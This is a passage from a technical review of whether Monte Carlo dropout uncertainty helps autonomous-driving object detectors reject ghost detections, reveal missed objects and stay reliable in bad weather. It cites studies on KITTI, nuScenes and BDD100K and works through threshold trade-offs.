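| Detector | Monte Carlo dropout | Ensemble of four | MIMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 1.087 (34%) | 1.013 (36%) | 0.987 (37%) |
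| SECOND | 1.145 (32%) | 1.096 (33%) | 1.044 (35%) |

Dropout had the worst score for ghosts in both detectors and the best score for correct boxes. Pitropov and colleagues explain both results by its higher confidence. Being more confident about every box improves the score on real objects but worsens it on ghosts. But the differences are small, and all the methods gave ghosts only about a one-in-three chance of being background. The scores also use probabilities averaged over the passes, so they do not show whether the passes disagreed more about ghosts.

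*Query2Uncertainty* (2026) tested dropout on nuScenes, where scenes are more crowded than in KITTI. It reports that dropout and ensembles performed poorly in 3D detection and were mainly overconfident, and that more passes did not help. It attributes this to the difficulty of matching boxes between passes when many objects stand close together. The experiments with different matching distances used PETR, a camera detector, so the evidence does not come from lidar alone. The results concern the quality of the uncertainty in general, not ghosts in particular.

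Other recent work obtains uncertainty from a single pass by training the network to output the amount of evidence for its prediction. Durasov, Mahmood and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation for 3D Object Detection via Evidential Learning*, report a 7 percent improvement over other uncertainty methods at judging box quality. *Ev-YOLO* (2026) applies the idea to a camera detector and finds that uncertainty about a box's position separates correct from wrong detections well on three driving datasets. These results suggest that uncertainty can carry information about false boxes, even if disagreement between dropout passes is a poor way to extract it.

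### Dropout compared with a predicted variance

Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues made the most detailed comparison on camera images, using KITTI and BDD100K. They ran EfficientDet-D0, a small camera detector, with a dropout rate of 0.05 and 10 passes. A rate of 0.1 already drastically reduced its performance. They also tested the BDD100K-trained detector on CODA, a collection of unusual road scenes.

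Their measure of aleatoric uncertainty needs no dropout. The network predicts a variance σ² for each box coordinate along with the coordinate itself, and training minimizes

loss = e² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

where e is the error of the coordinate. A large σ² reduces the first term when the error is large, but the second term penalizes the network for claiming a large variance everywhere. For a given error, the loss is lowest when σ² = e². Training therefore teaches the network to predict how far off its own box is likely to be. It can learn to do so from any visible sign of trouble, including one that more training data might remove, so "aleatoric" is a slightly misleading name for the result. By contrast, nothing in dropout training asks the spread between passes to match the size of the errors.

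Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues could not tell from average uncertainties alone which type of uncertainty best separated correct detections from false ones. Aleatoric uncertainty did separate them better than epistemic uncertainty about the box, especially on the noisier dataset. The best single measures were the entropy of the class scores and the aleatoric uncertainty divided by the box's width or height.

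They then combined three measures in a weighted sum, with weights tuned to catch as many false detections as possible while losing 5 percent of the correct ones. The epistemic uncertainty about the box received a weight of 0.03 on KITTI and 0.00 on the other two datasets. The aleatoric uncertainty received between 0.72 and 1.00. Leaving dropout out of the detector altogether made little difference:

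| Dataset | False detections caught with dropout | Without dropout |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 72.4% | 70.9% |
| BDD100K | 38.0% | 38.1% |
| CODA | 45.7% | 44.0% |

On KITTI, the difference of 1.5 points is within the variation between repeated runs. A weight of zero means that dropout uncertainty adds nothing once the other two measures are known, though it may still be related to errors. The combination did not include epistemic uncertainty about the class, which Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues replaced with entropy to save computation. This omission matters for ghosts because Feng and colleagues had noticed them in classification.

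According to the abstract, the method improves failure recognition by 36 to 60 percent using only aleatoric uncertainty and entropy. These are evidently percentage points, measured against single, unprocessed uncertainties. Most of the improvement comes from calibrating the uncertainties and scaling them by box size. Compared with single uncertainties that are also calibrated and scaled, the tuned combination gains only 3 to 12 points.

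These figures also cover all false detections, not only ghosts, and are averaged over required IoUs from 0.5 to 0.75. Many of the false boxes must therefore be badly placed boxes around real objects, which a predicted position error is well suited to detect. Entropy mattered more when the required IoU was low, so class scores may matter more for ghosts.

The studies do not agree about aleatoric uncertainty either. In 2018, Feng and colleagues found that it had little relation to accuracy and depended mainly on distance and occlusion. But their later review cites work that effectively removed false positives by setting a threshold on aleatoric uncertainty. Scaling may explain some of the difference, because Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues got their largest improvement by dividing the uncertainty by the size of the box.

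### What it costs to reject a box

Because a filter can only delete boxes, it removes false detections at the price of new misses. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues worked out how many false boxes a filter must remove for the exchange to be worthwhile. Let C be the number of correct boxes, F the number of false boxes and M the number of missed objects. If the filter rejects a share a of the correct boxes and a share m of the false ones, precision does not fall as long as

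m ≥ a

which is easy to satisfy. To keep F1 from falling, the filter has to meet a much stricter condition:

m × F ≥ a × (C + F + M)

For example, suppose a detector produces 900 correct boxes and 100 false ones, and misses 200 objects. F1 is twice the number of correct boxes divided by the sum of all boxes and all real objects, which is 1,800/(1,000 + 1,100), or 0.857. A threshold that rejects 5 percent of the correct boxes removes 45 of them and lowers the numerator by 5 percent. To keep F1 the same, the denominator must also fall by 5 percent, or 105. The number of real objects is fixed, so the threshold must remove 105 boxes in total, including 60 false ones. It therefore lowers F1 unless it rejects at least 60 percent of the false boxes.

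| False boxes removed | Missed objects | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no filter | 200 | 0.900 | 0.818 | 0.857 |
| 30 of 100 | 245 | 0.924 | 0.777 | 0.844 |
| 60 of 100 | 245 | 0.955 | 0.777 | 0.857 |
| 90 of 100 | 245 | 0.988 | 0.777 | 0.870 |

The condition is hardest to meet for good detectors. On KITTI, with about 20 false detections per 1,000 correct ones, a filter that rejects 5 percent of the correct boxes would have to remove at least 51 false ones. That is more than twice as many as exist, so F1 must fall even if the filter removes every false detection. On BDD100K, with 310 false detections per 1,000 correct ones, removing 38 percent of them is enough to meet the condition unless the detector misses more than half of all objects. In tests by Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, the filter met the condition on KITTI only when a correct box needed an IoU of 0.8, which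 turns many more boxes into errors, but it met the condition on BDD100K at IoU thresholds below 0.5.

A more cautious threshold can give a higher F1. When Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues allowed the filter to reject only 2 percent of the correct boxes instead of 5, it caught about half as many false ones, but the number it must catch to keep F1 from falling is 60 percent lower. In the example above, a filter that keeps F1 unchanged by catching 60 false boxes would then catch about 30 and need only 24, so F1 would rise slightly to 0.860.

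F1 weights missed objects and false boxes equally, but a car's designers may not. In the example, rejecting 5 percent of the correct boxes creates 45 misses. Even a perfect filter could remove only 100 false boxes in return, so such a filter helps only if a miss is less than 2.2 times as bad as a false box. If missing a pedestrian is ten times as bad as braking for a shadow, a filter that removes half of the false boxes must lose fewer than five correct ones to be worth using.

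These calculations are for a car that ignores rejected boxes completely. If the car instead slowed down gently or checked the spot with another sensor, a wrongly rejected pedestrian would not become a miss. The car would sometimes be unnecessarily cautious around real objects, and how often would depend on how much their uncertainty overlaps with that of ghost objects.

### Ghosts that every pass repeats

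Thresholding dropout uncertainty cannot remove some ghosts, because the network makes the same mistake in every pass. When many units contribute to an error, it persists under almost any dropout mask. If four passes score a bush as a pedestrian at 0.92, 0.90, 0.93 and 0.91, the mutual information is only about 0.001 bits, and a real pedestrian in plain view could produce the same scores. Raising the dropout rate would eventually change the scores for such a ghost, but it would also change the scores for real objects.

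Piroli, Dallabetta and colleagues (2023), in *LS-VOS*, describe how ghost objects arise in lidar detectors, such as when a detector takes roadside vegetation for a pedestrian. They note that the features the network extracts from such objects are often similar to those of real ones. When they are, dropout in the later layers would probably not produce more disagreement between passes than it would for a real pedestrian. Piroli and colleagues did not test this because they considered repeated passes too slow for a car.

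The detector's own selection of boxes makes steady ghosts more common among those it reports. Pitropov and colleagues kept a box only if it appeared in at least three of four passes. If a ghost appears in each pass with probability q, independently of the other passes, it survives this vote with probability

4q³(1 − q) + q⁴

A ghost that appears in 30 percent of passes survives the vote about 8 percent of the time, and one that appears in 90 percent survives about 95 percent of the time. If both kinds started in equal numbers, more than nine in ten survivors would be ghosts that appear in 90 percent of passes. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) calls the vote in a similar ensemble "itself a rejection rule". The vote removes much of the disagreement between passes before anyone applies an uncertainty threshold. A cut-off on the average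 score has a similar effect, because a ghost that appears in only some passes rarely reaches a high average.

Pitropov and colleagues' counts suggest that dropout passes share more errors than separately trained networks do. After the same vote, PointPillars had 39,274 ghosts with dropout and 31,844 with the ensemble, and SECOND had 33,541 and 24,871. The ensembles also kept more correct boxes in both cases, so stricter filtering alone doesn't explain their lower ghost counts. The gap is only indirect evidence, because the totals evidently include many low-scoring boxes that a car would ignore, and the single networks may have produced different numbers of ghosts before the vote. But we would expect such a gap if switching off units leaves many of a network's mistakes intact, while retraining from a new random start removes some of them.

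Dropout uncertainty is sometimes lower for wrong answers than for correct ones. Outside driving, Solkhan, Xiang and colleagues (2026) found in *SECURE-AI* that a cough detector's predictive entropy over 20 dropout passes was 0.451 for wrong answers and 0.571 for correct ones.

Other ghost objects come from lidar reflections. A laser pulse can bounce off a glass front onto another surface, and the lidar then records points where nothing exists. Ikeda, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost-FWL*, show that these points cause false detections, and note that more sensitive lidars record more of them. Dropout changes the network but not its input, so every pass receives the same reflected shape. If that shape looks like a person, every pass may well classify it as one. Ikeda and colleagues used the full record of each returning light pulse to identify and remove the false points before detection.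 This reduced the false positives caused by those points by a factor of 50.

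## Can the uncertainty reveal an object the detector missed?

Software calculates dropout uncertainty from the boxes a detector predicts, so an object with no box has no uncertainty estimate. If the detector overlooks a cyclist in all 20 passes, its output is the same as for an empty stretch of road. Monte Carlo dropout can therefore warn of a miss only if at least one pass responds to the object. No driving study published by late 2026 appears to have measured what share of a detector's misses it reveals this way, or how many false alarms it raises in the process. The evidence is mostly indirect, and the best results so far come from programs trained specifically to detect missed objects.

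### What is left of a missed object

Some missed objects appear in only a few passes. Others never reach the output because the network scored a well-placed candidate box too low, or because duplicate removal merged it with another box. The remaining objects produce no response in any pass, so dropout cannot reveal them.

Miller and colleagues (2022) traced each object missed by Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet to the step that caused the miss. They ran both detectors without dropout on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, and on ExDark, a set of photographs taken in poor light. The detectors missed 28 to 33 percent of the objects.

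| Cause of the miss | Faster R-CNN, COCO | RetinaNet, COCO | Faster R-CNN, ExDark | RetinaNet, ExDark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No candidate box covered the object | 20.0% | 5.9% | 7.1% | 0.0% |
| The adjustment moved the box off the object | 2.5% | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| The classifier took the object for background | 58.2% | 77.9% | 54.0% | 66.9% |
| The classifier took it for another kind of object | 12.2% | 9.5% | 23.0% | 20.4% |
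| Duplicate removal deleted the right box | 7.1% | 6.6% | 13.6% | 12.7% |

In the last two rows, the detector usually still reports a box at or near the object, but with the wrong class or a poor position. These cases make up 16 to 19 percent of the misses on COCO and 33 to 37 percent on ExDark. Software can check the uncertainty of these boxes, and a car that classifies a bus as a truck will probably still brake for it.

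Objects without a candidate box are the hardest to recover, because dropout applied after the region proposals, as in Feng and colleagues' lidar detector, gives no uncertainty estimate for them. This limitation matters more for Faster R-CNN than for RetinaNet, whose dense grid of candidates covers almost everything.

Most misses are objects that the detector classified as background. Dropout might raise such an object's score above the cut-off in some passes, but only if the score was already close. With a cut-off of 0.3, a pedestrian who scores 0.28 will probably be detected in many passes and one who scores 0.001 in none. The shares in the table do not show how close the scores were.

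In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) ran YOLOv8x, trained on COCO, on driving images from BDD100K and on DAWN, a set of traffic photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and sand. As a rough estimate, between 11 and 18 percent of the annotated objects had no matching box even at a cut-off of 0.001. Dropout passes would have to change the scores or boxes of these objects drastically to reveal them.

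### Counting the passes that find an object

The most direct use of dropout is to count the passes in which the detector finds an object. If it finds the object in W of T passes, the detection frequency is W/T. A pedestrian found in 6 of 20 passes has a frequency of 0.3, with a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7/20), or about 0.10. The detector may well miss this pedestrian in a normal run without dropout, but software can follow up on the six boxes.

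The grouping step can erase fainter traces. Lu and colleagues require at least three boxes per object, so they would keep the pedestrian found six times and delete one found twice. If an object has the same chance of appearing in each pass, independently of the others, the binomial formula gives the probability that it survives such a rule after 20 passes:

| Chance of appearing in one pass | At least one box | At least two boxes | At least three boxes |
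|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 26% | 8% |
| 10% | 88% | 61% | 32% |
| 30% | 99.9% | 99% | 96% |

Requiring at least three boxes discards most of the real objects that the detector finds in one pass out of ten. Keeping every box would retain them, but it would also retain every ghost object that appears once.

Grouping can also create misses by merging the boxes of neighbouring objects. In *Evaluating Merging Strategies for Sampling-based Uncertainty Techniques in Object Detection*, Miller, Dayoub and colleagues (2018) tested many grouping rules on the same kind of output, from 20 dropout passes of the camera detector SSD. They kept any group of two or more boxes, and their images showed everyday objects and underwater scenes, not roads. Mean average precision was 5.3 percentage points higher with the best rule than with the worst, and some rules made the detector less accurate than it was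 without dropout.

The same problem occurs in driving data. On nuScenes, *Query2Uncertainty* reports that grouping six dropout passes lowered mean average precision from 38.3 to 36.9 percent for the camera detector PETR and from 54.5 to 51.8 percent for the lidar detector SECOND. Many of the merged boxes belonged to small objects such as traffic cones and barriers. Dropout itself may have caused some of the drop, but a deep ensemble, which uses no dropout at prediction time, lost even more accuracy after the same kind of grouping.

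Even with perfect grouping, the frequency may add little to an ordinary confidence score. Suppose an object's score varies between passes according to a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the detector reports it whenever the score exceeds a cut-off c. The expected frequency is then

f = Φ((μ − c)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a cut-off of 0.3, a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.10, f is 0.31, or about 6 passes in 20. With a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the object would appear about once in 30,000 passes. If a normal run gives roughly the mean score, a single run with a cut-off of 0.2 would find the first object and miss the second, just as the 20 passes do.

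The frequency adds information beyond the mean score only through σ. Of two objects with the same mean score below the cut-off, the one whose score varies more appears in more passes. That would help if the scores of overlooked pedestrians varied more than those of bushes and shadows. If they vary equally, a ghost with the same mean score is as likely as a pedestrian to appear in 6 of 20 passes, and the car can't use a low frequency to distinguish them.

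Averaging the passes can prevent a few misses without using the uncertainty. Kraus and Dietmayer (2019), in *Uncertainty Estimation in One-Stage Object Detection*, trained a version of YOLOv3 with dropout on EuroCity Persons, a large set of street images with pedestrians and riders. They measured the log-average miss rate, which averages the share of missed pedestrians over several fixed levels of false alarms. It fell from 10.9 percent with dropout off to about 10.4 percent with 5 passes, so about 95 percent of the misses remained. Increasing the number of passes to 100 hardly changed the rate.

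### Accepting boxes with lower scores

A detector can recover objects with low-scored candidates much more cheaply by lowering its score cut-off. Taylor and colleagues derive how far to lower it from the number of false alarms, λ, that a designer would accept to avoid one miss. If a box has probability p of being real, keeping it costs 1 − p false alarms on average, and dropping it costs the equivalent of λp. The car should therefore keep the box whenever

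p ≥ 1/(1 + λ)

A designer who considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm would keep every box that is at least 9 percent likely to be real.

However, there are many false alarms. Taylor and colleagues chose cut-offs that limited the average share of missed objects to 20 percent. These produced between 1.6 and 6.2 false boxes per image on DAWN, and between 43 and 117 on the night-time images of BDD100K. A car could not brake for all of them, so it would need another way to tell which extra boxes are real.

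Uncertainty might do this job. *ObjectTransforms for Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction in Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* tests the idea with a filter that recolours each detected object several times and measures how much the detector's output varies. The cut-off of a YOLOv8 detector drops from 0.25 to 0.01, and the filter then removes the most variable boxes from the longer list. The results for 1,484 nuImages test images are:

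| Score cut-off | Uncertainty filter | Correct boxes | False boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | none | 3,349 | 938 |
| 0.01 | none | 4,818 | 1,864 |
| 0.01 | up to 0.19 | 4,156 | 908 |

The combination finds 807 more objects than the usual cut-off and produces 30 fewer false boxes. This is the best evidence that an uncertainty measure can reduce misses, but it comes from recolouring, not dropout. The filter also appears to have been tuned on the test images, which would make the result look better than it would on new ones. The task was fairly easy too. Even at a cut-off of 0.01, the unfiltered detector made only about 1.3 false boxes per image, perhaps because it had been trained on images from the same dataset.

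Dropout could replace recolouring in this scheme if real objects with low scores vary less between passes than ghosts do. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues found heavy overlap between correct and false boxes, which is a reason to doubt this, although they did not use such a low cut-off.

### Uncertainty across the whole image

One-stage detectors make a prediction for every part of the image, so they also produce uncertainty estimates where they report no object. Kraus and Dietmayer's YOLOv3 produces 120,960 candidate boxes for an image of 1,920 by 1,024 pixels. These candidates lie on a fixed grid, so boxes from different dropout passes can be matched by position, without grouping. In principle, a bright spot on a map of these uncertainties could mark a pedestrian the detector missed.

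Kraus and Dietmayer ran 50 passes with a dropout rate of 0.1 in 15 layers. They mapped the mutual information of the objectness score, which estimates whether a candidate contains any object. It was very low across the entire background and highest at the centre of objects. It also rose with the overlap between the candidate and the real object, so good candidates looked more uncertain than bad ones. They concluded that mutual information was not a practical measure of uncertainty.

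Kraus and Dietmayer attribute this to training. The objectness score is the only output also trained on background, and because most of every image is background, the network becomes very confident about it. If the network mistook a pedestrian for background, its uncertainty would probably be low there too.

Mutual information also has a mathematical limit, because it can never exceed the predictive entropy. If a pedestrian's average objectness is 0.01, the mutual information can't be higher than 0.08 bits, however much the passes differ. At an average of 0.25, the limit is 0.81 bits. A pedestrian who scores near zero in nearly every pass therefore can't stand out on the map. A lower cut-off would also find any pedestrian whose middling score lets them stand out.

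Software might still be able to use the maps to find missed objects by looking for moderately bright spots without a box. Where the background is almost uniformly dark, such a spot could be an object that the network partly recognized. Kraus and Dietmayer did not test this. Their maps would need some preparation first, because their detector uses nine sizes of candidate box and the uncertainties of different sizes are not on the same scale.

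Results on occlusion also cast doubt on whether dropout uncertainty identifies the objects a detector is likely to miss. In Kuznietsov and colleagues' tests, occlusion was one of the two strongest influences on what camera detectors missed. Kraus and Dietmayer compared how much of each annotated pedestrian was hidden with the uncertainty of the candidate responsible for that pedestrian. The predicted variance of the box's width, which needs no dropout, had a correlation of up to 0.50 with occlusion, while the dropout uncertainty had no correlation with it.

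### Warning about a whole frame

A car could also add up the uncertainty of all boxes in a frame and treat a high total as a sign that the detector has missed something. The car could then slow down, although the total would not show where the missed object is.

Such a total can look informative merely because crowded frames contain more misses. If a detector misses each object independently with probability m, a frame with n objects contains at least one miss with probability

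1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

If the detector misses each object independently with a probability of 5 percent, the chance of at least one miss is about 10 percent in a frame with two objects and 64 percent in a frame with twenty. Even if every box had the same uncertainty, the sum over all boxes would be about ten times higher in the crowded frame, so it would correlate with misses. Counting the boxes would work just as well. The sum also fails in one of the most dangerous cases, when the detector misses a lone pedestrian on an empty road, because there are no boxes and the sum is zero.

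A similar effect distorts confidence scores in the opposite direction. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tried to recognize nuScenes frames in which the lidar detector CenterPoint had missed a road user within a corridor 11 metres wide and reaching 50 metres ahead of the car. Treating a low maximum score as a warning gave an AUROC of 0.44 (here, the probability that a frame with a miss ranks above one without), which is worse than chance. Yatbaz and colleagues think that frames with misses tend to contain more objects, which makes a higher maximum score likely. Any frame-level test of dropout would have to control for the number of objects.

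Yatbaz and colleagues' own monitor uses statistics of the detector's internal activations over four consecutive frames and reached an AUROC of 0.70. When set to catch 80 percent of the frames with misses, it also flagged half of the frames without any. Of the 6,019 test frames, 918 contained a miss, so the monitor would give about 730 correct warnings and 2,560 false ones. They present it as a supplementary signal, not a standalone safety system.

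Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, built a similar monitor for camera detectors. It learns from labeled examples which patterns in four layers of the network accompany a missed vehicle or person. They compared it with a classifier trained in the same way on the detector's confidence scores, and the AUROC values were:

| Dataset and detector | Trained on confidence scores | Trained on four layers |
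|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| BDD100K, DETR | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 0.70 | 0.72 |

The internal features helped clearly on KITTI but hardly at all on the more varied BDD100K. Some of the monitor's false alarms were arguably correct, because Keser and Knoll found real vehicles in those frames that the annotators had not labeled. Neither they nor Yatbaz and colleagues included dropout in their comparisons, so it is unknown whether its repeated passes would have outperformed the confidence scores.

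A monitor can also reject images in which the detector is likely to miss objects. Zimmermann and Holzbach (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, compare a detector's internal features with those of a general-purpose vision model and reject images for which the two diverge. On COCO, the detector found 64.3 percent of the people across all images and 84.5 percent of those in the images the monitor accepted, at a false positive rate of 5 percent. The monitor does not help the detector find more people, and a car would still have to respond sensibly to the rejected images.

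### Programs that learn to find missed objects

The closest thing to a direct test of dropout on missed objects is a baseline in a traffic sign study, *Did You Miss the Sign?* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2019). When the study's detector missed a sign, some of its internal layers usually still responded strongly at the sign's position. The researchers trained a small classifier to decide whether such a response, where the detector reported no box, came from a missed sign or from something else.

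They compared three ways of finding missed signs in Belgian street images, each set to a recall of 80 percent:

| Method | Precision |
|---|---|
| classifier using the detector's internal layers | 90.0% |
| separate image classifier, trained on the candidates the detector rejected | 49.0% |
| separate sign classifier with dropout, low uncertainty taken as a missed sign | 28.9% |

With dropout, about seven in ten alarms were false, compared with one in ten for the best method. The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because the dropout classifier was trained only to distinguish three groups of signs, using images that all contained a sign. Walls and trees could therefore be flagged as unfamiliar only through its uncertainty. Dropout inside the detector, which is trained on plenty of background, might do better.

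The 80 percent recall is also less impressive than it sounds, because Rahman and colleagues count only the missed signs that caused a strong response in the layer they examined. Still, the classifier reached 90.8 percent precision on German images after training only on Belgian ones.

The region proposals of a two-stage detector could provide a similar starting point. Miller and colleagues found in 2022 that whenever Faster R-CNN's classifier mistook an object for background, the proposal stage had correctly marked the region as a likely object. They suggest treating a highly rated region with no reported box as a warning. A detector could then apply dropout to those regions alone, but this too is untested.

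Other methods use disagreement between images instead of between passes. *Failing to Learn* (Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues, 2018) follows each detected car from frame to frame with a tracker. If the tracker predicts a car where the detector reports none, the method flags a suspected miss. It does the same with stereo cameras by transferring the boxes from one camera's image to the other's. A classifier then sorts the suspected misses into real ones and false alarms, using features such as the position, size and overlap of the boxes.

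The whole system was trained on images from a video game and tested on KITTI with three detectors. Average precision for recognizing real misses was 0.87 to 0.94 with the tracker and 0.77 to 0.88 with the stereo cameras. The two sources complemented each other. For the most accurate detector, the tracker led to 1,335 predicted misses and the stereo cameras to 1,509, but only 493 appeared in both sets. Adding the recovered cars to the detectors' output raised F1 by 0.9 to 4.2 percentage points.

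This approach has an advantage over dropout because the image changes between frames. A car half hidden in one frame may be in full view in the next, whereas every dropout pass uses the same image. But Ramanagopal and colleagues acknowledge that the system can't find an object the detector never detects, and such objects aren't counted in the average precision either. They also point out that if the detector is ten frames late in detecting a car pulling out of a driveway, a collision may already have happened.

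A program can also estimate how many objects a detector missed without locating them. Wang and Zhao (2025), in *Uncertainty Meets Diversity*, blank out the regions where a detector has found objects in an indoor 3D scan and train a small network to predict the number of undetected objects from what remains. They use the prediction to decide which scans people should annotate next. Adding it to their selection method raised the retrained detector's mean average precision from 54.5 to 55.2 percent on one dataset and from 58.7 to 60.1 percent on another. These gains suggest that the prediction is somewhat informative, but they don't show how accurate it is. The detector also started with only 2 percent of the annotations, and at that stage it missed more than half of all objects. A road detector misses fewer, and the ones it does miss are likely to be harder to infer from the rest of the scene.

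## Does the warning still work in rain, at long range and with unfamiliar objects?

Dropout uncertainty often rises on unfamiliar images, but in some detectors bad weather hardly changes it. An uncertainty threshold fitted in good conditions can let through many more false boxes in other conditions, even if false boxes still generally have higher uncertainty than correct ones. The most careful evidence on thresholds comes from ensembles of lidar networks, not from dropout.

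### Why unfamiliar input should raise the uncertainty

Training two networks on the same daytime images pushes them to agree on those images, but they can still disagree on images of a foggy night. A Bayesian posterior contains many such networks, so their disagreement should grow as the input moves away from the training data.

*Sampling-free Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Using Approximated Variance Propagation* (2019) shows this pattern for dropout on artificial data. A small network learned a curve from inputs between 0 and 20, with a dropout rate of 0.1 before its last hidden layer. The standard deviation of its predictions across 100 passes grew for inputs outside that range.

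Dropout did worse in an experiment with handwritten digits. *The Peril of Popular Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2021) describes a classifier trained only on zeros and ones, which then received mixtures of one image of each:

t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₀

Dropout uncertainty was high at t = 0.5, where the image is an even blend of both digits. It was low for t below 0 or above 1, although the image there no longer resembles the training data. Uncertainty was also too low there for two Bayesian networks that did not use dropout. Only a Gaussian process, a statistical method that bases its uncertainty on the distance to known examples, gave high uncertainty for these images.

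*Deeply Uncertain* (2020) tested networks that estimated gravitational acceleration. Concrete Dropout, a version that learns its own dropout rate, had very small epistemic uncertainty for most test points, even far from the training data. *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) advises strong caution about the method. In its comparison, Gaussian processes and Bayesian networks became less certain away from the data, as they should.

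The variance formula for dropout before the last layer, p(1 − p) Σᵢ wᵢ²hᵢ², may explain the conflicting results. The variance depends on the size of the activations hᵢ, not on how familiar the input is. When a network extends a curve beyond its training range, the activations often keep growing, and so does the variance.

In a classifier, larger activations can have the opposite effect. Suppose the raw score for "car" has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Most passes then give scores between 1 and 3, which correspond to probabilities between 0.73 and 0.95. If an unfamiliar input triples all the activations, most scores lie between 3 and 9, and the probabilities between 0.95 and 0.9999. The probabilities are higher and vary less between passes. Fog could weaken the activations by reducing contrast. If it halved them all, the variance of the raw score would fall to a quarter, even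 though the image had become harder to interpret.

*Out of Distribution Data Detection Using Dropout Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) describes another possible cause, feature collapse, in which the later layers represent an unfamiliar object with the features of a familiar one. If a horse-drawn carriage and a van produce the same activations at one layer, dropout after that layer gives both the same uncertainty.

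### Strange objects and bad weather

A detector can assign only the classes it was trained on, so unfamiliar objects can cause false detections. Miller, Nicholson and colleagues (2018), in *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions*, used dropout to recognize such cases in synthetic images and in images from a mobile robot. They rejected detections whose class scores had high entropy after averaging over the dropout passes. This improved both precision and recall over an ordinary detector, but none of the images showed driving.

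Two years later, *Stochastic-YOLO* (2020) called dropout the best compromise between computation and robustness to changes in the data. The recent experiment by Müller and colleagues is less encouraging. For each of their three detectors, the table shows the percentage change from ordinary COCO photographs to two sets from COCO-O, one of objects in bad weather and one of objects drawn as tattoos.

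| Detector | mAP, bad weather | Predictive entropy, bad weather | mAP, tattoos | Predictive entropy, tattoos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | −38% | +38% | −76% | +97% |
| YOLOv8x | −17% | +9% | −69% | +22% |
| RT-DETRx | −12% | +0.6% | −69% | +33% |

In bad weather, RT-DETRx lost an eighth of its accuracy while its entropy barely moved. Paintings reduced its accuracy less than bad weather did but raised its entropy by 7 percent, so the size of the rise in entropy is a poor indicator of how much accuracy the model loses. Müller and colleagues suspect that YOLOv8x and RT-DETRx are inherently overconfident. They calculated entropy differently for Faster R-CNN, so its percentages are only roughly comparable with those of the other two. The photographs also show everyday objects, not mainly roads.

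The most direct test of dropout on road scenes in bad weather and light is a small one from 2021. It used 297 photographs, of which 22 show fog, 32 snow, 103 glare and 140 rain. A YOLOv3 detector made 20 passes over each image, with dropout after every convolution module. The dropout rate was 0.5 near the output and 0.03 elsewhere.

Three similar street scenes show the method's promise and its main weakness. The boxes generally varied more in a dark scene than in a sunny one with a little rain. In the third, water on the windscreen blurred the cars so badly that the detector found none of them, leaving no box whose uncertainty could have given a warning.

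Results for unfamiliar objects were just as mixed. Box uncertainty was high for a truck carrying an elephant, a person on the ground and a pedestrian with an umbrella. But the detector completely missed an overturned truck and a motorbike. It found another truck carrying an elephant in only three of 20 passes, and the three boxes were so similar that their variance was not particularly high.

The test therefore included a correction that also depends on the number of passes:

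corrected score = (M/N) × k × original score

Here M of N passes found the object, and k increases as the original result gets closer to the average of the passes. In most cases the correction brought the average score closer to the share of correct boxes, but it widened the gap for cyclists in fog and glare. The photographs are useful examples but weak evidence of how often the warning works, because they include no clear-weather group for comparison and the results do not include an AUROC for separating false boxes from correct ones.

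A larger collection from 2022 contains 1,126 images of difficult road scenes, with rain, snow, dust and glare as well as animals, fallen objects and overturned cars. Experienced drivers marked 2,555 of the objects as hard to recognize and 2,778 as normal. The first test on these images used an ensemble of five YOLOv5 networks, not dropout. With an entropy threshold of 1.0, the ensemble gave a warning for 90.0 percent of the objects that called for one. The rate was higher for unusual objects (96.5 percent) than for bad weather and light (89.5 percent). Of all the ensemble's warnings, 10.8 percent were false.

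These figures depend heavily on the threshold. Raising it from 1.0 to 1.2 reduced coverage from 90.0 to 53.7 percent, while the share of false warnings hardly changed. If fog or a new city shifted all the entropy values by 0.2, a fixed threshold could perform very differently.

### Triggering conditions

Such shifts fall under ISO 21448 (*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*), a standard for hazards that can arise when no part of the car is broken but a function is not good enough for the situation. The standard calls a specific condition that sets off such a hazard a triggering condition. Engineers have to judge whether the system responds acceptably to each one. If it doesn't, the standard's measures include changing the system, restricting where it may operate and handing over control.

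In *Uncertainty Representation in a SOTIF-Related Use Case with Dempster-Shafer Theory*, Patel and Jung (2025) give the example of a car with lidar driving at 60 km/h on a country road. It is about to overtake a cyclist while a truck approaches at 70 km/h in the other lane. Fog, the triggering condition, adds noise to the lidar points. The detector's training data included too little fog, so it may misjudge the cyclist's position and cause a collision.

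A car could try to manage this risk by rejecting boxes above an uncertainty threshold. Engineers would choose the threshold from recorded data so that few of the remaining boxes are false. But if the data were recorded in clear weather, any statistical guarantee would hold only for similar weather. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (October 2026), Patel and Jung tested what happens when conditions change.

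### Moving a threshold to another condition

Patel and Jung used ensembles of four PointPillars lidar networks, with the same design but different random starting points. They trained one ensemble on KITTI and one on nuScenes and considered only cars. A car counted as detected only if at least three of the four networks found it.

They measured uncertainty in two ways. The spatial indicator shows how much the boxes disagree:

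uₛ = 1 − (average IoU over all pairs of boxes)

The existence indicator depends on the confidence scores s₁ to s₄, with a score of zero for any network that finds nothing:

uₑ = 1 − (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄)/4

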